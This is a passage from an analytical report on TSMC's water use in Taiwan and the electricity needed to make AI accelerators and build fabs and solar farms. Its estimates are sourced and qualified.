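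This explanation is partly right, but the improvement at existing fabs is smaller than it looks. TSMC seems to have subtracted the new fabs' water without subtracting their layers, since removing 20% of the water lowered the figure for water per layer by 20%. The figure also leaves out reclaimed water, which would add about 27 litres per layer. If most of that water went to existing fabs, they used about as much water per layer as in 2010, or slightly more. They did take less from reservoirs, which is what matters most in a drought.

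Results also vary between older sites. TSMC's *Alliance for Water Stewardship (AWS) Report* compares water use per unit at nine sites with an earlier base year, which for most of them is the first year of mass production. It fell at seven sites, but rose by 34% at Fab 12B in Hsinchu and by 51% at one phase of Fab 14 in Tainan.

TSMC now judges its water use mainly by a "Water Positive" rate, which compares the water it replaces or restores with the water it uses. Desalinated water and river restoration both count, so the rate can improve even if making each wafer takes more water.

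### Where is water scarce?

TSMC uses about 299,000 cubic metres of tap water a day in Taiwan, but its share of the local supply varies widely:

| Science park | TSMC's use (cubic metres a day) | Regional supply (cubic metres a day) | TSMC's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | 98,000 | 660,000 | 14.8% |
| Tainan | 120,000 | 970,000 | 12.4% |
| Central Taiwan | 62,000 | 1,600,000 | 3.9% |
| Nanzih, Kaohsiung | 19,000 | 1,680,000 | 1.1% |

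Hsinchu has the least water to spare. TSMC's facilities there used 63,000 cubic metres a day in 2019, according to The Japan Times (2021), so their use has since risen by more than half. The Water Resources Agency says the area doesn't have enough water of its own and has to bring some in from reservoirs in neighbouring Taoyuan and Miaoli.

### What happened in the 2021 drought?

No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, for the first time since 1964, and the reservoirs that supply homes, farms and fabs ran low. In April 2021, the government cut water supplies to companies in two Taichung science parks by 15%. It also cut off non-industrial users in Taichung and Miaoli for two days a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers’ water supplies cut as drought threatens island’s reserves*. TSMC brought in water by truck. In statements from February to May, it said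 its production was unaffected.

Farmers had no such protection. The government stopped irrigation on 183,000 acres, about a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land, and compensated growers for lost income. Chuang Cheng-deng, who grows rice near TSMC's headquarters, told The New York Times (reprinted in The Japan Times) that he feared his customers would turn to other suppliers. Wang Yi-feng, deputy director of the Water Resources Agency, said harvests would have been poor even with irrigation, so giving the water to farms would have been "lose-lose". The restrictions outlasted that drought. Michigan Public (2023) reported that rice farmers in the south were barred from planting in 2023, for the third year in a row, and received subsidies instead.

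Farms use about 70% of Taiwan's water, so the government can free up a lot for industry by restricting irrigation. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, told Barrett that the chip industry uses 10% and homes the other 20%. Those shares leave nothing for other industries, so the 10% probably includes them too.

The clearest case of water affecting chip production was a small one in 2024. During a water scarcity warning from March to June, two of TSMC's Hsinchu fabs cut their water use by over 6% through "temporary production adjustments", according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *Certification Report* (2025). TSMC may have moved the work to other fabs, so this doesn't prove that it made fewer chips. Still, it is more direct evidence of a limit than there is for electricity in Taiwan.

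Water was still a concern for TSMC in June 2026, when C.C. Wei said he had wondered only a month earlier whether to start using water trucks, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). He added that talent was the company's biggest shortage.

### What has Taiwan built since then?

During the drought, Taiwan built two emergency desalination units that could together supply 28,000 cubic metres a day. Larger plants are taking much longer. The cabinet approved two in April 2023, each with a capacity of 100,000 cubic metres a day. The Water Resources Agency expects the one in Hsinchu to start producing water in 2028 and the one in Tainan in 2029. A third plant, in Chiayi, with a capacity of up to 100,000 cubic metres a day, is due in 2032, according to Taiwan News.

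In 2025, TSMC signed additional contracts for 136,000 cubic metres of desalinated water a day. That equals 46% of the tap water it now uses in Taiwan, and 68% of the combined capacity of the Hsinchu and Tainan desalination plants. It won't receive that much every day, because the agency plans to run the plants at low output in wet seasons.

Reclaimed water replaced 18% of the tap water that TSMC's Taiwan fabs would otherwise have used in 2025. A plant at Qiaotou was due to start supplying another 25,500 cubic metres a day to Fab 22 in Kaohsiung in 2026. Reclaimed water can be easier to purify than tap water because it contains less organic matter. TSMC says this let it use over 20% less of some purification chemicals.

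Taiwan has approved 19 reclaimed water plants with a combined capacity of 628,100 cubic metres a day, according to the Water Resources Agency. New developments that need more than 20,000 cubic metres a day must get at least half of their industrial water from such plants. The government also plans to link the island's reservoirs, which would help when only some regions are dry.

### Does a water limit become an energy limit?

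If Taiwan can always make more fresh water from the sea, desalination would take too little electricity to turn a water shortage into a power shortage. *Water Desalination Using Polyelectrolyte Hydrogel* puts the energy use of a full-scale reverse osmosis plant at 3.5–4.5 kWh per cubic metre, including treatment before and after the membranes. *Classical and Recent Developments of Membrane Processes for Desalination* gives a wider range of 3.5–6 kWh.

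Taiwan's plans suggest energy use in the upper part of that range. In slides published by the Water Resources Agency, the Hsinchu plant's contractor estimates that operating electricity will cause 90,426 tonnes of emissions a year. At 0.474 kg per kWh, the rate TSMC uses for Taiwan's grid, that implies 191 million kWh a year. If the plant produced 36.5 million cubic metres of water a year, it would use 5.2 kWh per cubic metre.

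| Way to secure the water | Million cubic metres a year | kWh per cubic metre | Million kWh a year | Compared with TSMC's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desalinate all tap water, low estimate | 127.1 | 3.5 | 445 | 1.5% |
| The same, at the Hsinchu plant's rate | 127.1 | 5.2 | 661 | 2.3% |
| The same, high estimate | 127.1 | 6 | 763 | 2.6% |
| Recycle all wastewater | 97.7 | 3.5 for the first 90%, 50 for the rest | 796 | 2.8% |

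The low estimate is an average of 51 MW, less than half of what one of TSMC's Arizona fabs would draw. It adds 43 kWh to the roughly 2,780 kWh needed for an 80-layer wafer.

The last row gives a rough estimate of the energy needed to recycle almost all the wastewater, as TSMC plans to do in Arizona. In 2025, it began building a reclaimed water plant there with "near-zero liquid discharge", meaning very little wastewater leaves the site. Membranes can recover most of the water, but the rest becomes so salty that such plants usually have to evaporate it, which takes far more energy. The 50 kWh is an assumption for evaporation. Even if evaporation took twice as much, recycling all of TSMC's wastewater would add only 4.5% to the company's electricity use.

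Fabs already purify and recycle water on site, so TSMC's total electricity use includes the energy for that. If each of the 469 million cubic metres of water that TSMC takes in or recycles needed 3.5 kWh of treatment, that would take roughly 1.6 billion kWh, or 5.7% of its electricity. The true figure could be higher or lower, because used rinse water is much less salty than seawater and needs less pressure to treat, but ultrapure water goes through many more steps.

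Northern Taiwan's reservoirs are most at risk from March to May, before the summer peak in electricity demand. The Water Resources Agency plans to run the new plants at full capacity in dry seasons and store the water in reservoirs, then cut back in summer to save power. The plants would still add to demand on spring evenings, but their 51 MW is less than 2% of the roughly 3 GW that Taiwan expects to have in reserve at night in 2029.

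The cost of desalination is no more of an obstacle for TSMC than the energy it uses. Some plants now produce desalinated water for around $0.50 per cubic metre, according to *The Role of Reverse Osmosis as an Essential Desalination Technology*. At that price, replacing all of TSMC's tap water would cost $64 million a year, about 0.1% of what the company plans to invest in 2026. Water from Taiwan's new plants may cost several times as much, but TSMC could still afford it.

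### What these sums leave out

The estimates leave out some of the energy needed to supply the water, but including it probably wouldn't change the result much. Pumping a cubic metre of water 100 metres uphill takes about 0.3 kWh, and long pipelines need more to overcome friction. Building the plants and pipes also takes energy.

Brine is more of a local problem. The Hsinchu plant will take in up to 304,000 cubic metres of seawater a day and return up to 204,000 as brine about one and a half times as salty as the sea. At a public meeting in 2025, a city councillor's office asked whether the brine would harm fish and fishers. The Water Resources Agency replied that its simulations showed salinity returning almost to normal within 300 metres. It also promised to reduce output if salinity exceeded a set limit, so the plant might have to produce less water during a drought.

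Construction time is a bigger constraint. The Hsinchu plant will take about five years from approval to start supplying water, while TSMC builds a fab in two to three. A fab that opens before its new water supply is ready has to share the existing reservoirs. Recycling more water on site could meet part of the need until then, but an official at the Hsinchu Science Park told the auditors that TSMC might run into limits on how much more it can save. He also warned against pursuing higher recycling rates "blindly" if the extra treatment harmed the environment in other ways.

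Local water rights can also matter more than energy. Phoenix is far from the sea, and Arizona gets 36% of its water from the Colorado River, whose flow could fall by 31% by 2050, according to Barrett. The state allocates water to cities by quota, so a fab there depends on its city's share and on how much water the fab can recycle. In Taiwan, the government decides who gets water in a drought, and so far it has put fabs ahead of rice farming.

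## How much power do factories need compared with the chips they make?

If the number of accelerators in use doubles every year, the factories that make them draw about 4% as much power as the accelerators do. At the slower growth rate of 2025, they draw about 2.5% as much. The chip industry as a whole uses a third to a half as much electricity as the world's data centres, but most of that is used to make chips for other products.

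### Deriving the ratio

Suppose N accelerators are running. Each draws power P and took energy E to make. The fleet grows at a rate of g per year, and owners retire a share d of it each year. Factories must therefore make g × N accelerators a year for growth and another d × N as replacements:

- power drawn by the factories = E × N × (g + d)
- power drawn by the accelerators = N × P

Dividing the first line by the second removes N:

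ratio = (E ÷ P) × (g + d)

The ratio is the energy break-even time (E ÷ P) multiplied by the rate at which new accelerators join the fleet.

This worked example uses 500 kWh for E, which is between the 400 kWh estimated for an H100 with its share of the server and about 555 kWh for a B200. P is 1.4 kW, the figure used earlier for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling. If the fleet doubles every year, g is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) rather than 1, because growth compounds during the year. If owners retire a fifth of the fleet each year, d is 0.2.

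- E ÷ P = 500 kWh ÷ 1.4 kW = 357 hours, or 0.0408 years
- g + d = 0.89 per year
- ratio = 0.0408 × 0.89 = 3.6%

A fleet of a million accelerators would draw 1,400 MW. Factories would be making 890,000 new ones a year. At 500 kWh each, that takes 445 million kWh, or 51 MW on average. Estimates for making an H100 and its share of a server range from 230 to 790 kWh, so the factories would draw 1.7 to 5.7% as much power as the fleet.

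The assumed retirement rate is probably too high for such a young fleet. If every accelerator lasted exactly five years, owners would now be retiring only the few made five years ago, when the fleet was 1/32 of its present size. That would lower the ratio from 3.6% to 2.9%.

By the same numbers, factories need about 41 MW of continuous power for each gigawatt of accelerators they make per year, whatever the growth rate. A gigawatt powers 714,000 accelerators at 1.4 kW each, and making them takes 357 million kWh, an average of 41 MW over the year. The gigawatt is the power the machines actually draw. Data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need and fill up gradually, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so applying this ratio to announced capacity would overestimate the power factories need.

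### The delay between making and running a chip

So far, the calculation treats an accelerator as running from the moment it is made. In reality, a wafer spends three months or more in the fab, and packaging, server assembly and installation take more time. Today's factories are therefore working for a future, larger fleet. If the delay is T years, the ratio becomes:

ratio = (E ÷ P) × (g + d) × e^(g × T)

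If the delay is six months and the fleet doubles every year, the last term is 1.41, and the ratio rises from 3.6% to 5.1%. A one-year delay would double the original 3.6% to about 7%. If the fleet isn't growing, the delay doesn't change the ratio.

For factories to draw as much power as the accelerators, the fleet would have to double about every ten days, assuming no delay. In the formula, g + d must equal 1 ÷ 0.0408, or 24.5 per year. Subtracting 0.2 for retirement (d) leaves a growth rate (g) of 24.3 per year, which gives a doubling time of 0.69 ÷ 24.3 = 0.028 years.

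The delay changes this result much more than it changes the 3.6%. If six months pass between making a chip and running it, the two power draws are equal when the fleet doubles every 69 days. That is still about 40-fold growth in a year, but far slower than doubling every ten days. At very high growth rates, the time a chip takes to reach a data centre matters more than the exact amount of energy used to make it. Neither calculation includes the energy needed to build the fabs.

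### What could make the ratio larger?

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were in the example.

| Change | Factories' power as a share of accelerators' power |
|---|---|
| None (E = 500 kWh, P = 1.4 kW, g = 0.69, d = 0.2) | 3.6% |
| E is ten times lower (50 kWh) | 0.4% |
| E is ten times higher (5,000 kWh) | 36% |
| Each accelerator draws half as much power | 7.3% |
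| Accelerators last three years (d = 0.33) | 4.2% |
| Accelerators last one year (d = 1) | 6.9% |
| The fleet grows by 50% a year (g = 0.41) | 2.5% |
| The fleet doesn't grow | 0.8% |

Even if E were ten times higher, the accelerators would draw almost three times as much power as the factories. An error that large is unlikely, since the estimates for the H100 were uncertain by about a factor of two. Several smaller changes could add up, though. If E is 790 kWh and each accelerator draws only 0.7 kW, lasts three years and starts running six months after it is made, the factories draw 19% as much power as the accelerators.

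More efficient chips raise the ratio of factory power to chip power only if each chip draws less power. A chip that does the same work with half the power doubles the ratio, because the factories' draw stays the same, but one that does twice the work with the same power leaves it unchanged. Recent history looks more like the second case. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

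The ratio is higher for accelerators that draw little power relative to the energy used to make them. Google's TPU v5e, with its share of the server, takes about 285 kWh to make and draws an average of 161 W, including cooling. A fleet of only these, doubling every year, would have a ratio of 18%. The 3.6% therefore applies to high-power, heavily used accelerators such as the H100, and a mixed fleet would have a somewhat higher ratio.

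E is also likely to rise as accelerators get more memory. TechInsights' forecast implies about 1,000 kWh for 2029. With another 175 kWh for the server, E would be more than double its value in the example. But if P also doubled, the ratio would be only slightly higher.

Counting the rest of the data centre's equipment raises the ratio too. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* puts the manufacturing emissions of a French cluster of 1,456 H100s at 2,169 tonnes of CO2e, or about 1,490 kg per GPU. The servers and GPUs account for 748 tonnes, and storage, cooling and power equipment for the rest. At 1 kWh per kilogram, the rate used earlier for servers, the ratio would be 11%. Much of this energy goes into making metal, pumps and transformers, so it puts little extra load on chip factories. Owners rarely replace cooling and power equipment, which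 lasts 20 to 25 years, but a growing fleet needs more of it straight away.

### Does the ratio match real data?

Alex de Vries-Gao, who also wrote Greenpeace's appendix on chip manufacturing, estimated that AI accelerator systems would use 46 to 82 billion kWh over a full year, according to w.media's *Measuring AI’s power appetite ‘bottom-up’*. If this estimate covers the 5.3 million accelerators that his appendix counts for 2023 and 2024, each draws 1.0 to 1.8 kW on average. The 1.4 kW in the example is in the middle of that range.

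His estimate for making the 2024 accelerators is 0.98 billion kWh, which is 1.2 to 2.1% of the electricity used to run the fleet. This estimate covers only the wafers, at about 245 kWh per accelerator. At 500 kWh per accelerator, the share would be 2.4 to 4.4%, a range that includes the example's 3.6%. This comparison checks the power per accelerator, not E. The number of accelerators hardly matters because it affects both the electricity used to make them and the electricity used to run them.

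The example's growth rate is higher than what the IEA observes or expects. In slides for the agency, Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, projects that electricity use will triple in AI-focused data centres between 2025 and 2030 and rise by 40% in conventional ones. The IEA's total for all data centres goes from 485 to 950 billion kWh over the same period. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 170 billion kWh in 2025:

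- 3 × AI + 1.4 × (485 − AI) = 950
- AI = 271 ÷ 1.6 = 169 billion kWh

Tripling in five years means a growth rate of 0.22 per year, which gives a ratio of factory power to chip power of 1.7%. Growth is slower partly because factories can't make enough parts. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

With growth of 50% in 2025, the formula puts the energy used to make accelerators and their servers at 2.5% of 170 billion kWh, or about 4.2 billion kWh. That is an average of 480 MW, roughly what four of TSMC's Arizona fabs would draw.

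### How much electricity does the whole chip industry use?

The world's chipmakers used roughly 135 to 200 billion kWh of electricity in 2024. The 29 companies in the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* used 145.6 billion kWh of energy that year, up from 58.3 billion in 2015. If electricity made up 93% of that energy, as at TSMC, they used 135 billion kWh of electricity.

The true total is higher because many chipmakers publish no usable data. An earlier version of the *Semiconductor Emission Explorer* covered 28 companies with 68% of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2023. If the other companies used as much electricity per wafer as these 28, the industry would have used about 200 billion kWh in 2024. The missing companies are probably smaller and may make simpler chips. If they used half as much per wafer, the total would be about 170 billion kWh.

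These totals seem plausible given how many wafers factories can make. In 2023, the world had capacity for the equivalent of 29.6 million 200 mm wafers a month, or 158 million 300 mm wafers a year. The 28 companies had 68% of this capacity and used 131.3 billion kWh, or about 1,220 kWh per 300 mm wafer of capacity. TSMC used 1,600 kWh per wafer of capacity in 2024, and we would expect it to use more than average because it makes so many advanced chips.

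A TechInsights model described by SemiWiki also gives some support to the companies' own figures. The model estimates a fab's electricity use from its equipment and processes. Its results matched the reported use of TSMC in Taiwan, SK hynix, GlobalFoundries and most of the Intel sites in the comparison. Its estimate for Intel's Oregon site was lower than the reported use, probably because Intel also develops new processes there.

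Most of the growth in the industry's energy use came from making more wafers. Between 2015 and 2023, world capacity rose by 80% and the companies' energy use by 125%, so energy per unit of capacity rose by about 25%. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, since the early data have gaps.

The next table compares the chip industry's energy use with that of data centres. The 2024 figure for data centres, 415 billion kWh, comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The 2030 figure comes from the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, as reported in Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The chip industry's figures for 2025 and 2030 assume that its energy use keeps growing by 10.7% a year, the average since 2015.

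| Year | Chip industry (billion kWh) | Data centres (billion kWh) | Chip industry compared with data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 135–200 | 415 | 33–48% |
| 2025 | 150–220 | 485 | 31–45% |
| 2030 | 250–370 | 1,000 | 25–37% |

The IEA puts data centres at about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so the chip industry used about 0.5 to 0.7%.

### Why is the industry total so much larger than the ratio?

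In the last table, the chip industry's total covers every kind of chip, while the data centres' total covers only some of the places where chips run. Phones, laptops, televisions, cars and washing machines also contain chips, and they use power outside data centres. The table therefore doesn't show that making chips takes a third to a half as much power as running them.

Like a phone's processor, many of these chips use little electricity over their lives. It would be fairer to compare the industry's electricity use with that of every device with a chip in it, but it would be hard to decide how much of a car's or washing machine's electricity to count.

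AI accelerators were still a tiny part of chip production in 2024. Greenpeace estimates that they required about 185,000 wafers for processors and 587,000 for memory, including the base dies, or about 0.5% of the world's 2023 capacity in total. Making them used a similar share of the industry's electricity, 0.5 to 0.7% (0.98 billion kWh out of 135 to 200 billion). The estimate leaves out Google's TPUs and the ordinary processors, memory and storage in AI servers. Including these would probably raise the share to between 1 and 2%. For 2025, the 4.2 billion kWh calculated above is 2 to 3% of the industry's electricity.

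Ordinary servers account for more, but probably not for most of the rest. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier analyses which found that manufacture caused 2–8% of the lifetime emissions of business computing equipment. Conventional data centres used about 315 billion kWh in 2025 (485 − 170). If the same percentages held for electricity, making their equipment would take 6 to 27 billion kWh a year. Allowing for growth adds about a third, which brings the high end to about 37 billion kWh. Some of this energy goes into steel cases and circuit boards, but even if it all went into chips, at least three-quarters of the industry's electricity would be left for chips used outside data centres.

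Much of this production uses older equipment. According to SemiWiki, 300 mm wafers made up about 70% of the silicon area the industry shipped in 2023. The other 30% was other wafer sizes, mostly smaller, which makers of AI accelerators don't use.

### How large could AI's share become?

AI could account for 6 to 9% of the chip industry's electricity by 2030, although the forecasts behind this estimate may be too high. Greenpeace takes three scenarios from McKinsey for the number of wafers that AI will need and multiplies them by the energy per wafer:

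| Scenario for 2030 | Processors (billion kWh) | Working memory (billion kWh) | Flash storage (billion kWh) | Total (billion kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2.4 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| Base | 4.9 | 14.1 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| Ambitious | 7.3 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 37.2 |

Working memory accounts for about 60% of the electricity in each scenario. Greenpeace assumes the energy per wafer will stay the same until 2030. Fabs will probably become more efficient, but newer nodes take more energy, so the two effects may partly cancel.

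TechInsights forecasts that making AI GPUs will cause 21.6 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2030, up from 1.8 million in 2024. If each kilogram again corresponds to 1 kWh, that is 21.6 billion kWh, close to Greenpeace's base scenario. TechInsights puts this at 8.7% of the chip industry's emissions. The company also forecasts that the whole industry's emissions will grow by 8.3% a year to 277 million tonnes (TechInsights' *Semiconductor Sustainability*), which would make AI's share about 7.8%.

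TechInsights gives the growth rate in the GPU forecast as 64.5% a year, but at that rate the forecast's twelvefold rise in emissions would take only five years. The forecast covers six years, from 2024 to 2030, so the correct average is about 51% a year.

Both forecasts are hard to reconcile with the IEA's. At 500 kWh per accelerator, 23.1 billion kWh would be enough to make 46 million accelerators in 2030. At 1.4 kW each, they would use 570 billion kWh a year, more than the roughly 510 billion that the IEA's projection implies for all AI-focused data centres. Factories would therefore be making enough accelerators to replace the whole fleet in one year. Accelerators with much more memory would explain part of the gap, because each would need more wafers and factories would make fewer of them. McKinsey's scenarios may also be too high, or the IEA's projection too low.

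At the IEA's growth rate, the formula gives about 9 billion kWh for 2030, or 17 billion if E doubles to 1,000 kWh. Even the figure in Greenpeace's ambitious scenario is only 7% of the electricity that AI-focused data centres would use.

Tom's Hardware's *Each EUV chipmaking tool consumes as much power as a small city* reports a forecast that all the fabs with EUV scanners will together use about 54 billion kWh a year by 2030 (the article prints the unit as gigawatts). Even if all of that electricity went into making AI chips, it would be only 11% of the electricity for AI-focused data centres. The forecast looks low, since TSMC alone used 28.8 billion kWh in 2025 and is growing quickly, but the fabs would have to use nine times as much as forecast to match the AI data centres.

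### A small ratio can still mean a large load on one grid

The worldwide ratio of a few percent understates the burden on Taiwan's grid, because companies install accelerators in many countries but nearly all the chips inside come from a few places in East Asia. Greenpeace estimates that in 2024 Taiwan supplied 38% of the electricity for making AI chips, South Korea 32% and Japan 30%.

Factories making 100 GW of accelerators a year, about eight times the rate the formula implies for 2025, would need 4.1 GW of continuous power. If Taiwan's share were still 38%, it would need about 1.6 GW, more than half of the 3 GW the island expects to have in reserve at night in 2029. At the 2025 rate, Taiwan's share is about 180 MW.

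On Taiwan's own grid, however, the chip industry is expected to use an average of 5.9 GW in 2026, about five times the most power that AI data centres have applied for through 2035.

Not all of the local loads are due to AI, however, as South Korea's planned cluster at Yongin shows. The high-bandwidth memory in an H100 takes about 100 kWh to make, or 8 MW of continuous power for each gigawatt of accelerators made per year. If future accelerators needed six times as much energy for memory per gigawatt, that would rise to 49 MW. Yongin's 15 GW would then be enough to make the memory for about 300 GW of accelerators a year, five times the average power that the IEA's projection implies for all AI-focused data centres in 2030. Most of the planned load must therefore be for other kinds of memory, for suppliers or for growth that may not happen.

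Some grids could run short of power for fabs while the world as a whole has plenty. But a new location would need little power for fabs compared with what their chips use. In Arizona, developers have asked the utility APS for nearly 17 GW. If APS supplied half of that and accelerators used all of it, making those accelerators within one year would take about 350 MW, almost exactly what TSMC's first three fabs there will draw.

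## Would energy limit chip factories that could be built much faster than today?

If robots could build fabs in weeks, energy would still limit chip production, mostly because the finished chips need power stations. With today's solar panels as the only source of new energy, the number of accelerators in use could double no faster than about once every 13 months. Making the chips and building the fabs would take only about 1% of that energy. Growth today is slower, partly because lithography machines and long power lines take years to arrive.

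### Which takes longer, the fab or its power?

A fab in Taiwan takes about two years to build. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds fabs, described a very large one there that took about 20 months, according to Semiconductor Digest. He put the usual time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe.

Older records show a much smaller gap between Taiwan and the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020. TrendForce reports that the average time from groundbreaking to production was 654 days in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. These figures leave out the permits and design work that come before groundbreaking. TSMC now hopes to build its later Arizona fabs in about two years each, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

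| Project | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fab in Taiwan | 20 months to 3 years | Exyte; TrendForce |
| Fab in the United States | about 3 years | Exyte |
| Large power station in Taiwan | often over 10 years | TrendForce |
| Gas plant in Arizona | about 6 years, including 4 for the turbine | The utility APS |
| Dedicated line to one site in Taiwan | about 2 years | Taipower |
| Long line across South Korea | up to 22 years | KEPCO's slowest line |
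| Solar farm with batteries | 1 to 2 years after permits | Assumption |
| Rented gas turbines on site | 1 to 2 months to install | APR Energy |

Power takes longer than the fab when the site needs a new power station or a long power line. Near a strong substation, the line and the fab take about equally long, and the tools are more likely to be late. ASML, the only maker of EUV scanners, had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). In October, its chief executive said that supply would still fall short of demand in both years. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, 2026, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*).

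An EUV scanner draws about 1.2 MW, and EUV accounts for roughly a tenth of a fab's electricity, so each new scanner adds about 12 MW to total fab demand. A new 1 GW gas-fired power unit could supply fabs with about 80 scanners. When scanners are scarce, a chipmaker can still get more from the ones it has. For example, TSMC is converting some N5 tools to make N3 chips, which requires no new building or power line.

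### Who expects fabs to go up much faster?

Some researchers expect AI to shorten construction times greatly. They imagine combining artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do, with robots that can do the physical work. Robot factories could then build more robots and more factories. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages: AI directs human workers, robots replace those workers, and finally microscopic machines assemble products. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year with present physical technology, and they think the doubling time could eventually fall to days.

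Energy plays a small part in their argument. According to Forethought, the research group that published their work, they expect rapid industrial growth to increase the supply of energy and computing. They leave resource limits out of the growth calculation for simplicity. The researcher Carl Shulman makes a similar case in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2024). He expects output to double every few months until natural resources run short.

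Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has studied the energy limit in far more detail. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The estimate comes from Part 1 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses American government data on what each industry buys from the others. The estimate assumes that industries use today's production methods and that all output is reinvested.

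Robots could supply the labour to build a fab, which Blaschitz puts at 30 to 40 million working hours. About 8,000 robots working around the clock could put in 35 million hours in six months (35 million ÷ 4,380 hours per robot). At Binder's figure of 1 kW per robot, they would use 35 million kWh, about 3% of what one of TSMC's Arizona fabs uses in a year.

It is less clear that thousands of robots could work in one building at once, or do the work in any order. Binder thinks robot crews could build large factories in three to six months, and points out that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. A fab is harder to build, because it has many connections to install and needs a working cleanroom. Blaschitz's example has 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections for power, gases, water and so on, and most of the tools can't run until the cleanroom works.

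### How much energy does it take to build a fab?

Building and equipping a fab takes roughly as much energy as the fab uses in 1.7 years, but this figure could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The estimate starts with the materials for Blaschitz's large fab, which include 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 785,000 cubic yards (600,000 cubic metres) of concrete. Steel takes about 13 MJ per kg to make, and concrete about 0.8:

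- Steel: 83 million kg × 13 MJ ÷ 3.6 = 300 million kWh
- Concrete: 1.44 billion kg × 0.8 MJ ÷ 3.6 = 320 million kWh
- Tools: 2,000 × 20,000 kg × 100 MJ ÷ 3.6 = 1,110 million kWh

The total is 1.73 billion kWh, compared with the 1.04 billion kWh that each Arizona fab uses in a year. Much of it is fuel for furnaces and kilns, so only part of it would come from the grid. The figures for tools are the least reliable. They assume that an average tool weighs 20 tonnes and takes 100 MJ per kg to make, several times as much as plain steel, because tools have complex parts.

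In Krishnan and colleagues' study, the energy embodied in a fab's tools equals 35% of the energy the fab uses over ten years, or 3.5 years of use. Including the building raises this to about 4.1 years. Binder's input-output data imply that the American chip industry's buildings and equipment embody only as much electricity as the industry uses in 235 days, or 0.6 years. This figure is lower partly because it counts the electricity embodied in materials as part of the industry's use and is based on factories running almost without a break.

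A fab that lasts for decades spreads this energy over a huge number of wafers. A rapidly growing industry can't do that, because most of its fabs are new. If output grows at a rate of g per year, builders must add g times the existing capacity each year. Let K be the energy needed to build a fab, measured in years of the fab's own energy use. Then:

energy for building fabs ÷ energy for running them = K × g

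| Fab output doubles every | K = 0.6 | K = 1.7 | K = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% | 12% | 28% |
| 2.6 years (ASML's 30% a year) | 16% | 45% | 108% |
| 1 year | 42% | 118% | 284% |
| 2 months | 250% | 707% | 1,705% |

If output doubles every year, the middle estimate implies that building fabs takes more energy than running them. Building and running them would together use about 8% as much power as the accelerators, compared with the 3.6% calculated earlier for running them alone.

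Construction also changes the speed at which factories would use as much power as the chips. Without it, the fleet had to double about every ten days. With it, the condition becomes:

0.0408 × (g + 0.2) × (1 + K × g) = 1

Here 0.0408 years is the accelerator's energy break-even time, and 0.2 is the share of accelerators that owners retire each year. If K is 1.7, the two uses of power are equal when the fleet doubles every 74 days. The range for K gives 46 to 114 days. If another six months pass between making a chip and running it, the 74-day figure rises to about 130 days. An industry growing that fast would have to plan power for its factories as well as its data centres.

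### How fast could the power supply grow?

Power stations also take energy to build. Suppose solar farms supply 100 GW on average, and builders use a share s of it to make more solar farms. If a solar farm takes T years to generate the energy used to build it, they add 100 × s ÷ T gigawatts in a year, so the supply grows at a rate of s ÷ T per year.

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a T of 1.57 years for an American power sector built from large solar farms, counting the energy used throughout the supply chain. Studies that count the energy used to make the panels themselves give about a year. Adding batteries to supply power at night would lengthen both times.

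| Share of output reinvested (s) | Doubling time if T = 1.57 years | Doubling time if T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 50% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 13 months | 8 months |

In the last row, every kWh goes into making more solar farms, so none is left to run a chip.

Building the power supply for one accelerator takes far more energy than making the accelerator. An H100 and its share of the server draw 1.4 kW, and building enough solar power to supply them takes about 19,000 kWh (1.4 kW × 1.57 years × 8,760 hours). Making the accelerator takes about 500 kWh, and building enough fab capacity to make one a year takes another 850 kWh (1.7 × 500). The power supply therefore limits how fast chip factories can expand, unless chipmakers can use power that already exists.

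The next table shows how an economy would have to divide its energy if it ran only on its own solar power and used that power only for AI. Solar construction takes a share equal to g × T. The rest is split between running accelerators and making them in the ratio 1 to 0.0408 × g × (1 + 1.7 × g). For simplicity, the calculation assumes that nothing wears out.

| Accelerators double every | Building solar farms | Making chips and building fabs | Running accelerators |
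|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 21.8% | 0.5% | 77.7% |
| 2.6 years | 41.2% | 0.9% | 57.9% |
| 18 months | 72.5% | 0.9% | 26.6% |
| 13 months | about 100% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Even if K is 4.1, chips and fabs take only 1.4% of the energy when the fleet doubles every 18 months. With today's solar panels, better data on the energy used to make tools would hardly change the answer.

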